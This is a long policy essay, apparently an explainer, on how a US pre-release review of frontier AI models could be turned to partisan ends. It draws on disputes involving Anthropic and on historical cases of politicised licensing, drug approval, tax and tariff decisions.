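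Several people who dislike regulation hold nearly the same view. Londoño still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he concludes that the White House's informal control is worse because companies cannot trace or dispute it. He also concludes that an administration needs only some legal tool to retaliate, such as export controls or a supply-chain designation. He asks Congress for a regime bounded by statute. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the blogger thezvi blames the people who fought earlier, milder rules, arguing that an unprepared government will improvise badly in a crisis. Leicht's account of political incentives supports a similar conclusion. If frightened officials will always seek control, refusing to set up a review in calm times only means that they will use some other form of control in a crisis.

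Just Security describes a "Chokepoint State", where officials control access to things people need, such as money, goods or information, to reward allies and punish enemies. One example it gives is the administration's offer of privileged access to federal funds for universities that accepted its terms. Just Security says these techniques are older than Trump. It considers the choice between regulation and a free market misleading, and thinks it more useful to ask how any scheme distributes power between the White House and private companies. Simply refusing to legislate leaves that distribution as it is.

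A good reply to this objection is that presidents may already have the leverage, but a standing checkpoint would make it easier to use. In June, Lutnick had to single out Anthropic and stretch export law to reach it, and the company made this public the same night. An official with the power to approve models could instead ask another technical question or leave the file untouched, and the developer would come to ask what was wrong. There would be no letter to leak and no order to challenge. Because developers release new models every few months, each would have to return for approval several times a year. This is the point of Castro's remark about the Pentagon dispute, that a government with control over every release could have pressed its case without having to find a special means of pressure.

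A statute would also settle legal doubts that now protect developers. In June, Anthropic could argue that Commerce had no authority over remote access to a model. If Congress had expressly authorised officials to block releases, a company could still argue that they had acted for a bad reason, but that is harder to prove than a lack of authority.

The reply works against a licence that officials can withhold by doing nothing. It is weaker against a review with a short deadline, after which the developer may release the model unless officials have given written reasons why not. The reply also depends on pressure remaining hard to apply without a checkpoint, but applying it may get easier after the first time. After Commerce acted against Anthropic, the White House only had to ask OpenAI for a restricted launch. The present arrangement may already give officials much of the ease of a checkpoint,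 without the rules that a statute could attach to one.

People who want no review at all therefore have to take away some existing powers as well as oppose a new department. The Cato Institute accepts this in its analysis of a House bill on AI, where it argues that export controls can do far more damage to speech than official complaints about particular content. It wants Congress to restrict all the executive powers that a president could turn against AI developers, including tariffs and emergency declarations. That position is consistent but hard to enact, because Congress would have to narrow powers that presidents of both parties use against foreign adversaries, and get a president to sign the bill.

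Sexton acknowledges a problem for supporters of a bounded power. If Congress lets the executive branch decide on releases, he writes, future administrations, "not to mention the current one", could weaponise that authority. Licensed private auditors might reduce the White House's influence over the decision. But under the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill that provides for such auditors, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk reports it to the secretary of commerce, who decides whether to suspend the model.

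## How would a government turn a safety review to partisan ends?

A commerce secretary could suspend a model to avert a disaster or to punish a critic, and might send the developer the same letter in either case. The party out of power will dislike much of what reviewers do and will be tempted to call it abuse. To judge such accusations, people need a test that separates partisan use from policies the other side merely opposes.

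### A test for partisan use

Partisan use means using a public power to help or harm a party, its allies or its critics for reasons the law does not allow. One way to check for this is to imagine that the same model, with the same test results, came from a company with the opposite politics. If officials would have treated that company differently, politics affected the decision.

This comparison misses partisan demands that officials make of every developer. For example, officials could tell all developers, friendly or hostile, that their models must not dispute the president's account of an election. That demand would help one party and have nothing to do with the hacking ability that the review is meant to measure. Detecting such abuse therefore also requires asking whether officials could state their real reason in public and name the law that lets them act on it.

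A president who campaigned on strict review might, once in office, hold every frontier model for 90 days. The other party might hate the policy, and companies that supported its candidates might lose money. That wouldn't be partisan use, even if the policy was foolish or exceeded the president's powers, because officials would hold a friendly company's model for just as long and the review is meant to prevent cyberattacks. It would become partisan use if the president exempted a donor, or if he imposed the delay because a hostile company was the only one about to launch. There are so few frontier developers that a rule formally covering all of them can easily be aimed at one.

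Partisanship is harder to identify when a president holds a critic's model for 60 days because of a real but minor flaw. Officials may describe the flaw truthfully and still be using it as an excuse, if they let, or would have let, an ally launch with the same flaw and fix it a week later. Politics may also explain only part of the delay. The flaw might justify three days, for example, and officials might add the other 57 out of resentment. When no other model has had that flaw, outsiders have no similar case for comparison. Even the officials may not be sure of their own motives, because people who resent a company tend to find its mistakes more alarming.

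### What officials could do

Delaying one company's model takes the least effort, because officials only have to decide that they have not finished. The June order sets no deadline for their report or for the end of the partners' stage, so they can always ask for one more test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials told companies to submit models that were as close as possible to launch-ready. A company that waits has a nearly finished product earning nothing. The framework would also limit its employees' access to the model during the review, so the company might not be able to use it for its own research. The dates of the officials' questions and the company's answers would be the evidence of a deliberate delay, but neither side has to publish them, and outsiders often don't know when the company had planned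 to launch.

Officials could also set the threshold so that it covers only a critic's model. The order gives them discretion over both which skills the benchmark measures and what score triggers coverage. Suppose three companies' models score 71, 74 and 82. A threshold of 70 covers all three, while a threshold of 75 covers only the strongest, and officials could defend either on security grounds. If they chose 75 after seeing the scores because the strongest model came from a critic, the only evidence might be the date on a classified document. The critic would learn that its model was covered, but not necessarily how its competitors' models had scored.

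If a threshold hurts a company, that is weak evidence that anyone intended it to, because even the companies can disagree about who gains from a rule. The framework leaves out open models, and Nolan reports that this could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face less review. Yet some developers of open models fear it will hurt them because customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

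To control what a model says about politics, officials would need to make demands that go beyond the cyber benchmark. They could do this privately or through contracts. Castro raises the second possibility, noting that many frontier developers also sell to the government. A contract term could look like an ordinary customer's preference, and Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". Researchers could detect a shift in a company's models by asking each new version the same thousand political questions. Finding the cause would be harder, because developers retrain their models constantly and may have decided for themselves that the old answers were slanted.

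A government needs only a say over the list of trusted partners to give its friends early access to new models. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place on the list as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

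A president could also favour states governed by his own party. Under the order, officials are to help state and local authorities get covered models "where appropriate", so he could make sure those states were able to defend their networks first. A list of successful and rejected applicants would be good evidence of any favouritism, but the administration has not published one.

Even a lopsided list of partners could have an innocent explanation. Partners have to protect the model from theft, which is easier for large companies, and large companies also tend to have political connections in Washington. Officials also have interests of their own. In the spring of 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to its first Mythos model from roughly 50 companies to 120. Platformer reports that the White House cited security but also worried that Anthropic would lack the computing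 power to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. Neither reason was partisan, though the second had more to do with the government's convenience than with public safety.

Reviewers also learn things that a rival, an investor or a campaign would like to know, such as when a model will launch and which of its safeguards fail. An official with access to this information could misuse it by passing it on, even without any power to decide the review. The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that detailed logs would record who uses the models. Logs could help catch someone who copied a model, but not someone who described its test results by phone. Officials from several offices take part in each review, so a leak would have many possible sources. If the testing centre's staff report informally to the White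 House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says they were asked to, political appointees could learn a company's secrets without leaving much of a record.

Leniency towards a favoured company may be the hardest abuse to discover and could do the most damage. Officials might skip a test or accept a weak fix. The company would have no reason to complain and its competitors would not know the results, so the public might learn of the danger only after an attack. The Brennan Center notes that some developers have made large donations to Trump or projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. This shows an opportunity for favours, but does not show that any company has received one.

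Official clearance could also help the company after an accident. In the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño*, Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage if the government had cleared its model. Published test results would help independent experts spot a review that was too easy. The testing centre had published more than forty evaluations, but in June the White House ordered it to stop, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

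An official who wants to influence an election needs to control the timing of model launches or test results for only a few weeks. He could hold back a model that the other party's campaign was counting on, or keep an alarming test result quiet until after the vote. Journalists can compare launch dates with the electoral calendar, but many launches will fall near an election by coincidence. Suppose four developers each launch a model every three months, independently of one another. There is then about an 80% chance that at least one of them plans a launch in the last 30 days before an election. Officials would therefore usually have a launch they could delay, and critics could usually find a suspicious date even if no one had interfered.

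### Why companies may comply without an order

Officials can do much of this through informal pressure, using threats or hints to get a company to act without a formal order that it could challenge. The company then has to compare the cost of complying with the expected cost of refusing, which is the chance that refusal brings a delay, multiplied by the length of the delay and the loss per day.

A company might lose $20 million for each day its model is late and see a 30% chance that refusing a government demand will cause a 60-day delay. Its expected loss from refusing would be $360 million (0.3 × 60 × $20 million), so if its managers cared only about money, they would accept any demand that cost less. Dropping a customer the president dislikes or softening the model's answers about him would cost far less.

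The figures are invented, but real companies have faced losses of this size. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, estimates in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the potential cost of the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic is hundreds of millions of dollars. A court suspended the sanctions, but the group argues that other companies still took them as a warning.

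Managers should count only the risk that refusal adds. If a company that complies still has a 10% chance of a 60-day delay, refusal adds 20 percentage points to that chance, at an expected cost of $240 million. The cost could be higher if each day of delay hurts more than the one before because rivals keep launching better models. But a company that gives in may face another demand at its next release. Managers may also care about more than money, or fear losing employees and customers who despise the concession. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite the likely cost.

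A deadline or a quick appeal makes refusal cheaper for the company. The table still assumes a loss of $20 million for each day of delay. With the deadline, the company can launch after ten days whatever the officials think. The appeal takes 15 days and succeeds four times in five. When it fails, the company waits the full 60 days, so the average delay is 24 days.

| Rules | Chance that refusal brings delay | Average delay | Expected cost of refusing |
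|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline or appeal | 30% | 60 days | $360 million |
| Ten-day deadline | 30% | 10 days | $60 million |
| Appeal | 30% | 24 days | $144 million |
| Appeal that also deters officials | 10% | 24 days | $48 million |

Suppose officials make a demand that would cost the company $100 million. The company would give in if it had no protection, or if its only protection was an appeal that officials did not fear. It would refuse if it had the ten-day deadline, or if the prospect of losing an appeal made officials less likely to retaliate.

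These savings disappear if officials have another way to stop the model. After the June controls, the Brennan Center suggested that the administration might act before its testing window had closed. If the commerce secretary can send an export-control letter on the eleventh day, the company has to count the other 50 days again.

### Why outsiders may not be able to tell

If the review criteria are classified, outsiders may be unable to tell honest caution from favouritism. They see only that a model went in for review and that, weeks later, officials cleared it or asked for changes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that officials are biased against a company, and then hears that they have held its model for 40 days over a secret finding. If biased and honest reviewers were equally likely to do that, the observer should still put the chance of bias at one in five. To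 learn more, the observer would need to know what the finding was and what happened to other models with the same problem.

The Fable case fits more than one explanation. Leicht describes agonising rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its safeguards before the administration was satisfied. Careful officials would have insisted on that, but officials who wanted to hurt the company might have too. Officials may also have simply overreacted. In *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* (Vigliarolo, 2026), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, says that gaps in the order could lead officials to give short-term security worries too much weight.

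Officials may keep their hacking tests secret in good faith, because attackers could learn from published tests and developers could train models to pass them. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the classified threshold as a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics. Voters then have to take the officials' reasons on trust.

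Statistics can reveal bias that no single decision would prove, but only with enough decisions to compare. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names only four models, from three companies, that the government had handled or received early by 4 August. Suppose the number grows to eight in a year, half from the president's critics and half from his friends, and officials delay three of the critics' models and one of the friends'. If four of the eight were going to be delayed anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide against the critics about 24% of the time. With 80 reviews in the same proportions, chance would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 times.

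Even a large sample of reviews could mislead, because one company's models might be better at hacking than the rest and deserve longer reviews. A fair comparison would have to account for the classified test scores. Several reviews of models from the same company are also not independent evidence. It may be unclear whether a company is a friend or a critic of the president, since it can donate to him and argue with him in the same year.

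The most serious problem is that successful pressure doesn't show up in data on delays. A company that gives in to a demand releases its model on time, so a statistician would count its review as fair. Delays reveal bias only when some companies refuse, and if every critic gave in, the record would show no difference between critics and supporters.

The companies are best placed to compare their treatment, but they also have the most to lose by complaining, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for their next release. Others have complained instead. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

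An investigator with access to the files could learn more from a few documents than from a table of delays. The documents might show whether officials set a threshold before or after they saw the scores, or whether an earlier model with the same flaw was released on time. Private messages might show why officials asked for one more test.

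## What happened when governments held similar powers over other industries?

Investigators and judges have obtained documents of this kind about the use of older federal powers. Federal officials use these powers to decide who may run a television station, which medicines need a prescription, which groups are exempt from tax and which importers are exempt from a tariff. Critics have accused presidents of both parties of using such decisions for political ends, and in several cases an inquiry or a court has examined the accusation.

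We can't infer from these cases how often such abuse happens. They are well known because something went wrong and somebody found out, so they exclude both the licences that officials renewed without considering politics and the abuse that stayed secret. Counting the scandals by party would also mislead, because the count depends on who left records and who looked for them.

### Television licences under Nixon and Trump

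In 1972 the company that published the Washington Post also owned television stations, whose licences it had to renew with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) every three years. On 9 August, as the paper was reporting on the Watergate break-in, President Nixon dictated a memo to his adviser John Ehrlichman. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* lists the memo's topics, which include the Post's publisher Katharine Graham, television licences and "post-election plans". The log gives only the subjects, so it is weak evidence by itself. But on a White House tape from 15 September, Nixon told aides that the Post would have "damnable, damnable problems", and that it had a television station whose licence it would need to renew.

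Around the turn of the year, rival applicants filed three challenges to the Post's licence in Jacksonville, Florida, and one to its licence in Miami. Some of the applicants had ties to Nixon, including a finance chairman of his Florida campaign, but no one has proved that the White House recruited them. The company kept both stations, but Graham later wrote that defending them took two and a half years and cost more than a million dollars, and that the company's market value fell by more than half. Share prices were falling generally, so the challenges may explain only part of that loss. Even so, a president could hurt the Post without the FCC refusing a renewal, because a long dispute was itself expensive.

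The second Trump administration made its threats in public. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", according to the lawsuit that ABC (2026) later filed. ABC briefly suspended the show. On 28 April 2026, a day after Trump complained about Kimmel again, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply early to renew their licences. The stations had 30 days to prepare applications that ABC says ordinarily take months. CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026) reports that the licences still had two to five years left.

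Carr's stated reason for the early review was that Disney, ABC's owner, might have discriminated unlawfully through its diversity policies. The FCC has the authority to investigate that, and it told the court that an injunction would "only hobble" its efforts, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. But Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) reports that the commission had not used its early-review power for more than half a century and had never reviewed all of a network's own stations at once. The FCC wrote in its order that ABC had only "purported to respond" to its questions, as quoted in TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*, but Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden appointee, found that Disney had responded to every one.

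Judge AliKhan blocked the FCC's review of ABC's licences on 25 November 2026. She found that Trump had called eleven times in two years for the FCC to take the licences away, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders", according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her as saying "This is not a close case." AliKhan thinks ABC is likely to win, but her order is only a preliminary injunction, so the case continues. Carr says the FCC will appeal, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026).

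ABC's lawyers told the court that the network had already changed its programmes under pressure. Its talk show The View stopped hosting political candidates in the months before the midterm elections. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, went on YouTube instead of television. ABC had a reason to stress the harm, but if its account is right, the threat influenced election coverage before the FCC had held a hearing and before the injunction, which came three weeks after the elections.

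A test for partisan use has to compare how an agency treats an administration's friends and critics, and four complaints against television networks come close to allowing that comparison. In January 2025 the departing Democratic chairwoman of the FCC, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed four petitions to punish networks for their political coverage. Three came from a group aligned with Trump, and the fourth sought to block the renewal of a Fox station's licence in Philadelphia, according to NPR (2025). Carr took over days later and revived the three complaints, against ABC, CBS and NBC, but not the Fox petition. Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License* reports that the FCC is still resisting an attempt to make it review the Fox challenge. The complaints alleged different faults, so Carr might have had a neutral reason to separate them, but unlike Rosenworcel he treated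 the friendly network differently from the critical ones.

Broadcast licensing resembles AI review because both give officials power over companies whose product is close to speech. But a station stays on the air while the FCC considers its licence, and earns money to pay its lawyers. The pressure on a developer with an unreleased model could be worse in that respect.

### Medicines: Plan B and the Covid vaccines

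Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best when a woman takes it soon after sex, so having to get a prescription first can make it much less useful. In 2003 its maker asked the FDA for permission to sell it without one. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, and its reviewing staff agreed. In May 2004 a senior official refused anyway, citing a lack of data on girls under 16. Critics said the Bush administration was trying to please religious conservatives.

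In 2005 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that the office directors who would normally have signed the FDA's refusal to allow Plan B to be sold without a prescription disagreed with the decision and did not sign it. The auditors also found that, of the 67 applications to drop a prescription requirement that the FDA decided from 1994 to 2004, Plan B's was the only one it refused after its advisers recommended approval. The FDA allowed sales to adults without a prescription in 2006. In 2009 Judge Edward Korman, a Reagan appointee, found that the agency had delayed in bad faith and under political pressure, and ordered it to reconsider the age limit.

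By December 2011 a Democrat was president, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, was ready to remove the limit. Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled her. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug approval before. Sebelius said that some girls can become pregnant at 11 and that the company had not shown that girls that young could use the drug properly. Obama said he had not taken part in the decision but supported it, as the father of two daughters. Critics suspected that he wanted to avoid a fight over teenage sex in an election year.

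In December 2011, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius stopped the FDA from approving the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step for sale without a prescription to buyers of any age. In April 2013, in Tummino v. Hamburg, federal judge Edward Korman called her decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He ordered the FDA to make such contraceptives available without a prescription or age limits. The Obama administration appealed but dropped the appeal in June, ten years after Plan B's maker first applied to sell it without a prescription.

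Korman found that politics rather than science decided the matter, so this was partisan use, even though neither administration was punishing the manufacturer for its politics. A company with the opposite politics would probably have fared no better. The case is also a warning to people who trust one party with a review power, because officials under both Bush and Obama delayed the drug and cited the safety of young girls.

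In 2020 the White House wanted the FDA to authorise a Covid vaccine faster. In September the agency drafted guidance asking companies that sought emergency authorisation to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the final dose. This made an authorisation before the election on 3 November very unlikely. Trump said the guidance sounded political and the White House might not approve it. Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner Trump had appointed, later told a House subcommittee that White House officials had objected to the two-month wait.

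The White House had the guidance for about two weeks without clearing it. On 6 October the FDA published the same criteria in a briefing paper for its outside advisers. The White House cleared the guidance that day, and Trump called the rules a "political hit job". Ten days later Pfizer's chief executive said the company would not apply before late November, when it would have the safety data. Pfizer announced its trial results six days after the election.

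Trump's complaint deserves the same scrutiny as complaints about him, since FDA staff could in principle have chosen the two-month wait to hurt his campaign. But they set one standard for every company before any had final results, and gave a medical reason that outsiders could check: serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within weeks. The wait may still have been a mistake, even if it wasn't partisan. More than 700 Americans a day were dying of Covid that October, so if the rule delayed vaccination at all, it probably led to more deaths.

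AI review is supposed to work more like drug approval than broadcast regulation, with specialists testing a product for danger before the public gets it. But the FDA has a statute, decades of precedent and advisers who vote in public. Women and health groups, rather than the manufacturer, sued the FDA over Plan B, and they could use the agency's own record against it. People who want an AI model that officials are withholding have no such record.

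### Tax exemptions for political groups

In 2010 many new political groups, including branches of the conservative Tea Party movement, applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax-exempt status. The law limits how much campaigning such groups may do, so the IRS had a legitimate reason to look at some of them closely. Conservative groups complained that the IRS was singling them out, and Congress asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) to investigate.

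TIGTA (2013) found that in early 2010 the IRS began using inappropriate criteria to select applications for tax-exempt status for extra review. Staff picked out groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, or with aims such as to "make America a better place to live", instead of looking for signs of campaigning. Managers left the criteria in place for more than 18 months. Staff also asked groups unnecessary questions. Of the 296 potential political cases the auditors examined, 160 were still open in December 2012, some after more than three years and two elections.

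The IRS also flagged some liberal groups. The Treasury inspector general's *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) examined 17 other criteria, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and successors to the left-wing group ACORN. The auditors found 146 applications with signs of political activity that the IRS had processed while those criteria were in use, and could confirm that it had selected 83 of them because of the criteria. A bipartisan Senate report in 2015 had already concluded that most of the groups the IRS flagged were conservative, though some were left-leaning.

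An internal IRS count from July 2012 listed 199 applications from social-welfare groups that the agency's screen had caught. Judging by their names, about three quarters of the groups seemed conservative and fewer than ten liberal. The count does not show how many groups of each kind had applied. Tea Party groups were multiplying at the time, so even a fair screen might have caught more conservative groups than liberal ones, though it would not have selected them by name.

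No inquiry showed that President Obama or his White House ordered the screening. The Justice Department found mismanagement but no political motive that would support charges, and closed its criminal investigation in 2015. The IRS had scrapped its lists by June 2013 and later carried out all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. In 2017, under Trump, it apologised to conservative groups in a legal settlement. Most likely, staff used political names as a shortcut for finding political activity, and managers were slow to correct them.

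Reviewers of AI models could also single out a company without any instruction from the president, if they came to think it was careless and looked harder at everything it sent them. The IRS had kept a list of affected cases for only one of the 17 criteria, so the auditors could not be sure they had found every case. An auditor of AI reviews would need a log that officials had kept from the beginning, and the public has no way of knowing whether one exists.

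### Tariff exemptions and political donations

In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for favouritism in thousands of decisions on tariff exemptions. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, it let importers apply for exemptions product by product. The Office of the US Trade Representative alone decided on the applications, and it had published three criteria: whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China.

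Importers filed 52,747 applications. Fotak and colleagues kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies and had complete data. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. They then used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how a company's donations changed its chance of approval. They counted donations from the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, so companies could not have given to get an exemption. The model controlled for company size, profits, industry, type of product and, in the main version, the official criteria.

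A company that had given one standard deviation more to Republicans, relative to its assets, was 3.94 percentage points more likely to get an exemption, which would raise a 14.6% chance to about 18.5%. The same increase in giving to Democrats made approval 3.40 points less likely, which would lower that 14.6% chance to about 11.2%. Judging by share prices in the days around the announcement, an approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value.

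The penalty for giving to Democrats is the most telling result. If donors did well only because they had more chances to explain their problems to officials, giving to either party should have helped, or at least not hurt. Fotak and colleagues conclude that politicians rewarded supporters and punished opponents. The official criteria still mattered, so politics influenced the decisions but did not fully determine them. Donations and lobbying together produced an estimated 94 extra approvals, after subtracting the exemptions that companies lost because of their donations.

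The same team also studied exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department handled these, posting applications for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Across 14,671 of these decisions, donations made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the idea that openness protects against favouritism, but the department also approved almost 89% of applications, which left less room to favour donors. The inspector general also warned in 2019 that unrecorded contacts between officials and interested companies gave an appearance of improper influence.

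There are several reasons for caution about the main result:

- Companies do not donate at random. Those that favoured Democrats may have imported different goods, and the model compares products only within broad categories.
- The average company filed about 19 applications, so the 7,015 decisions concern only some 360 companies.
- The data leave out donations to super PACs, the committees that can raise unlimited sums.
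- All the decisions come from one administration. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues say they are only now getting data on the relatively few exemptions that Biden's officials handled.

Fotak and colleagues also contradict themselves. They write that officials "virtually never" approved products on China's list of strategic industries, and they estimate that being on the list lowered the chance of approval by 67 percentage points. But their averages imply that officials approved about 23% of applications for listed products and only 9% of the others. The donation results held up in many other versions of the model, including some without the strategic-industry variable, so the error may not affect them. It is still a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

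The exemptions resemble the export licences that Commerce required for Fable and Mythos, since in both cases a trade official controls a valuable permission and can cite the national interest. But AI reviews are much rarer than exemption decisions, and a bias of four percentage points could not be detected from only a few a year.

### What helped officials resist pressure?

The cases differ in what outsiders could see and how long the pressure lasted. The last column of the table gives the time from the start of the dispute or practice to its end, or to the first court order that stopped it.

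| Case | Criteria public in advance | Outside experts | Similar decisions to compare | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post licences, 1972–75 | Only a vague standard | No | Yes, other stations' renewals | About 2½ years |
| ABC licences, 2026 | Only a vague standard | No | Almost none | 7 months; appeal planned |
| Plan B, 2003–13 | Yes | Yes | 67 | 10 years |
| Covid guidance, 2020 | In dispute until published | Yes | Several companies under one standard | About 2 weeks |
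| Tax exemptions, 2010–13 | Not the screening lists | No | Hundreds | Over 3 years |
| China tariffs, 2018–20 | Yes, but loosely worded | No | Thousands | Nobody stopped it |

Six cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, especially since the features often occurred together. The two FDA cases are the most useful to compare because they involve the same agency. The FDA had respected staff and outside advisers both times, yet it held out for two weeks over vaccines and lost for years over Plan B. The most likely explanation is that politicians wanted different kinds of decisions. In 2020 they wanted a vaccine authorized early, which required scientists to vouch for it and a company to apply. With Plan B they wanted to block approval, which one senior official could do by refusing to sign.

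If that is right, experts are better at preventing a reckless approval than at ending an unjustified delay. In AI review, they might stop officials from approving a political ally's dangerous model, especially if they could publish their findings. They would do less for a critic of the administration whose model officials were holding back, and a deadline would help that critic more.

Career staff have a mixed record. At the FDA, they disagreed with their superiors and left written evidence that auditors and a judge could use. At the IRS, they drew up the lists. Their job security lets them resist a president but does not make them fair, so someone outside the office has to be able to check their work.

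Published criteria helped most when they were precise. Anyone could check whether a company had followed half of its volunteers for two months. But it was unclear how much harm to "American interests" justified a tariff exemption, so officials could favour donors while still citing the rules. They could do the same under a published AI framework that required only that a model not threaten national security.

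A long run of similar decisions helped people detect bias but did not prevent it. The auditors had 66 other cases to compare with Plan B, so they could show that it was an exception. But the tariff study appeared years after the companies had paid the tariffs.

Lawsuits ended the Plan B dispute and have stopped the ABC review for now. ABC won its injunction about three months after it sued, which is quick for a federal case, and AliKhan relied heavily on Trump's and Carr's public statements. ABC would have found it much harder to win against a chairman who ordered the same review but said little in public and mentioned only discrimination. Frontier developers also release new models about every three months, so a developer that sued over a delayed model and won as quickly as ABC might by then be ready to replace that model.

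## Has AI oversight already been used for partisan ends?

Since March 2026, Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon in two courts over whether officials punished the company for its views. One court has ruled for Anthropic and the other against it. The lawsuits have made public an unusual amount of the government's private reasoning, though they concern a military contract rather than the review of new models. Other accusations against the Trump administration rest on thinner evidence. Republicans have an older complaint that President Biden's officials used the threat of regulation to control what people could say online.

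### Biden's officials and the social media companies

In 2021 Biden's aides pressed Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to remove or demote posts about Covid vaccines that they considered false, and said they were doing so to protect public health. In July Biden said the platforms were "killing people", and days later his communications director said the White House was reviewing whether the platforms should be liable for what their users posted.

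The pressure is well documented. In emails that a House committee obtained, a Facebook executive asked why the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made, and a colleague blamed pressure from the administration and others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the committee in August 2024 that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company for months, though he said the company made the final decisions. YouTube's owner, Alphabet, gave a similar account in September 2025. Both companies were writing to a powerful Republican chairman, so they had some reason to present themselves as victims.

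Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued. A district judge found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed about some of them. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in Murthy v. Missouri, because none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. To win an order against future pressure, a plaintiff had to show that an official would probably make a platform restrict that plaintiff's posts again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the platforms had begun restricting such posts before many of the officials' requests, and often used their own judgement afterwards.

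The Court did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully, so neither Democrats nor Republicans can cite Murthy to settle whether the officials engaged in censorship. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a dissent, which two colleagues joined, that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional".

Even if Alito was right, unlawful pressure is not always partisan. In January 2021 White House staff asked Twitter to remove a post about vaccines by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was a Democrat at the time. This suggests they cared more about the claim than about the party of the person making it, although an administration also benefits when fewer people hear criticism of its policies. Many of the officials' messages are now public, but they can't show how many posts the platforms would have removed without being asked.

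Some Republicans say Biden also pushed ideology into AI models. In his 2023 executive order on AI, he told agencies to advance equity and prevent discrimination by algorithms. In December 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee described his AI policy as an attempt to control speech. Critics often point to Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to account for cases where that made no sense.

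The evidence for this claim is much weaker than the evidence about social media. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests, but it did not tell them how their models should answer political questions. A company might have tried to please the administration anyway. To show that officials caused a change, an investigator would need messages in which officials asked for it or employees said they made it because the administration wanted it. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with Biden's officials about AI.

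### The order against "woke AI"

Trump cited the Gemini pictures when he signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also show "ideological neutrality", which means that developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

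The official reason for the order is that the government should not pay for inaccurate or slanted tools. A president of either party could want that. But Trump's main example of a harmful ideology was diversity, equity and inclusion, and he listed critical race theory and "transgenderism" among the concepts that concerned him. He gave no example of a right-wing slant. The Center for American Progress mentions the order among the administration's efforts to influence what AI models may say. Developers usually build one model for many customers, so a rule for federal contracts could change the answers everyone gets.

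The guidance that followed was milder than the order's title suggested. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies to put both principles into their contracts. Developers would mostly have to provide documents about how they built and tested a model, and a way for users to report bad answers. They would not have to pass a standard test of political opinions, but an agency could end a contract if a developer broke the terms and did not fix the problem.

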